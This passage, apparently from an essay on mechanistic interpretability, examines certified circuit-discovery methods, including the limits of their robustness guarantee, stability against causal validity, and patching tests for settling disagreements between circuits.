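The final circuit leaves out components on which the method abstains. In the five-edge example, A would probably stay, while the votes on B, C, D and E would be split, so the circuit would be just A with either dataset.

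This also gives a mathematical guarantee. With 60% deletion, any one image is present in only 40% of the runs, so replacing it can change at most 40% of the votes. A component with 95% of the votes would keep at least 55%, still a majority. For a threshold τ and a deletion probability p, the number of edits that a majority is sure to survive is

r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1, so the guarantee covers one change to a set of 50 images. This guarantee is weaker than the paper's claim that the certified circuit "provably remains unchanged". A component that falls from 95% to 55% still has a majority but no longer passes the 95% threshold, so rerunning the whole method on the edited dataset could leave it out.

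In the language experiments, r reached 59 because p was 0.99. But each task had only 100 discovery prompts, so a run would use one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs would use none unless the code prevents it.

The paper reports a mean overlap of 0.973 between circuits from 40 seeds, averaged over 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each seed changes the random deletions but uses the same 50 images per class. The result therefore shows that 1,000 votes are enough to settle the selection of most components, but it doesn't test whether new photographs would give the same circuit. The ordinary algorithm makes no random deletions, so on fixed images it should select the same components every time and score 1. The 0.973 isn't comparable with the bootstrap average of 0.561, because the bootstrap changes the data.

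In a more relevant test, Anani and colleagues looked for each class's circuit again in different image collections. Certified circuits generally overlapped more across collections than ordinary ones, although both varied widely on ImageNet-O. For image models, the method took only 2.4 times as long as finding a single ordinary circuit, because they stored each image's scores and reused them.

### Why agreement doesn't show that a circuit is correct

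A method that always returned the same arbitrary edge would have a perfect Jaccard index. An approximation can also make the same error on every sample. If gradients underestimate an edge's effect on every prompt, all 1,000 votes will exclude the edge even if it matters, and the result will look certain.

*CIRCUS* (2026) provides some evidence that stability and causal importance differ. It ran a circuit-discovery method in 25 configurations and kept the 625 edges, 2.5% of the total, that appeared in all of them. Edges that appeared in more configurations had much higher influence scores, but the measured effect of removing components had a correlation of only 0.29 with stability.

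Anani and colleagues also cite accuracy as evidence for their certified circuits. When they switched off everything outside the certified circuit in an image model, the model classified 95% of the ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 83% for the ordinary circuits and 78% for the full model. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that most classifiers mislabel, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full model 7%.

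Those scores are weak evidence about how the model works, because each circuit was tested only on pictures of its own class. A crocodile circuit that labeled every picture "crocodile" would score 100%. A circuit that is right on 94% of the pictures also can't be a faithful account of a model that gets 93% of them wrong. The circuit may well have isolated the features that the model associates with crocodiles, which is useful but different from showing how the model works.

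The language results are better evidence because the full model gets nearly all the prompts right in most of the tests. On new Greater-Than prompts, certified circuits matched the full model's 100% accuracy with 1% of the edges, compared with 4% for EAP-IG.

### Testing circuits against new interventions

In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat stability and causal validity as separate requirements. To test causal validity, they recommend removing the circuit to see whether the behaviour fails, and keeping only the circuit to see whether the behaviour survives. Both results need a comparison with random sets of components of the same size. They also recommend swapping the circuit's activations between inputs with different behaviours to see whether the output changes to match.

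Similar tests could settle much of the dispute over unstable circuits. Suppose two analyses each find 20 edges and share ten, so their Jaccard index is 0.33 and they disagree about 20 edges. A researcher can patch those 20 exactly, on 100 prompts that neither analysis used, with about 4,000 forward passes instead of the 6.5 million needed to patch every edge. If none of the disputed edges has much effect, alone or together, the disagreement is harmless and the paper can report the shared ten. If some have large effects and only one analysis found them, that analysis is better. If the effects are large with one kind of corruption and small with another, the circuit describes the model's response to the first kind, and the paper has to specify that corruption whenever it makes a claim about the circuit.

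New interventions can't show that a circuit is complete, because both analyses may have missed the same edge. To test completeness, researchers need models whose mechanism they already know, such as small transformers with weights set to carry out a chosen program. They can then count how many of the true edges each analysis finds. If analyses with a higher Jaccard index also find more of the true edges, stability is a reasonable guide to correctness in models whose mechanism is unknown. But a hand-built model may be easier to analyse than a trained one, because training can leave several components doing the same job.

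A small version of these checks is enough for Liu's claim about layers 7, 10 and 11 of Pythia-1B. Liu could run four analyses on the same seeds and items, measuring recovery in either probabilities or logit differences and taking the patched activations from control prompts with either balanced or random labels. If the three layers restore "dog" in all four, the claim doesn't depend on these choices. Repeating the search over all 560 combinations of three layers in each analysis would show whether many other sets do just as well.
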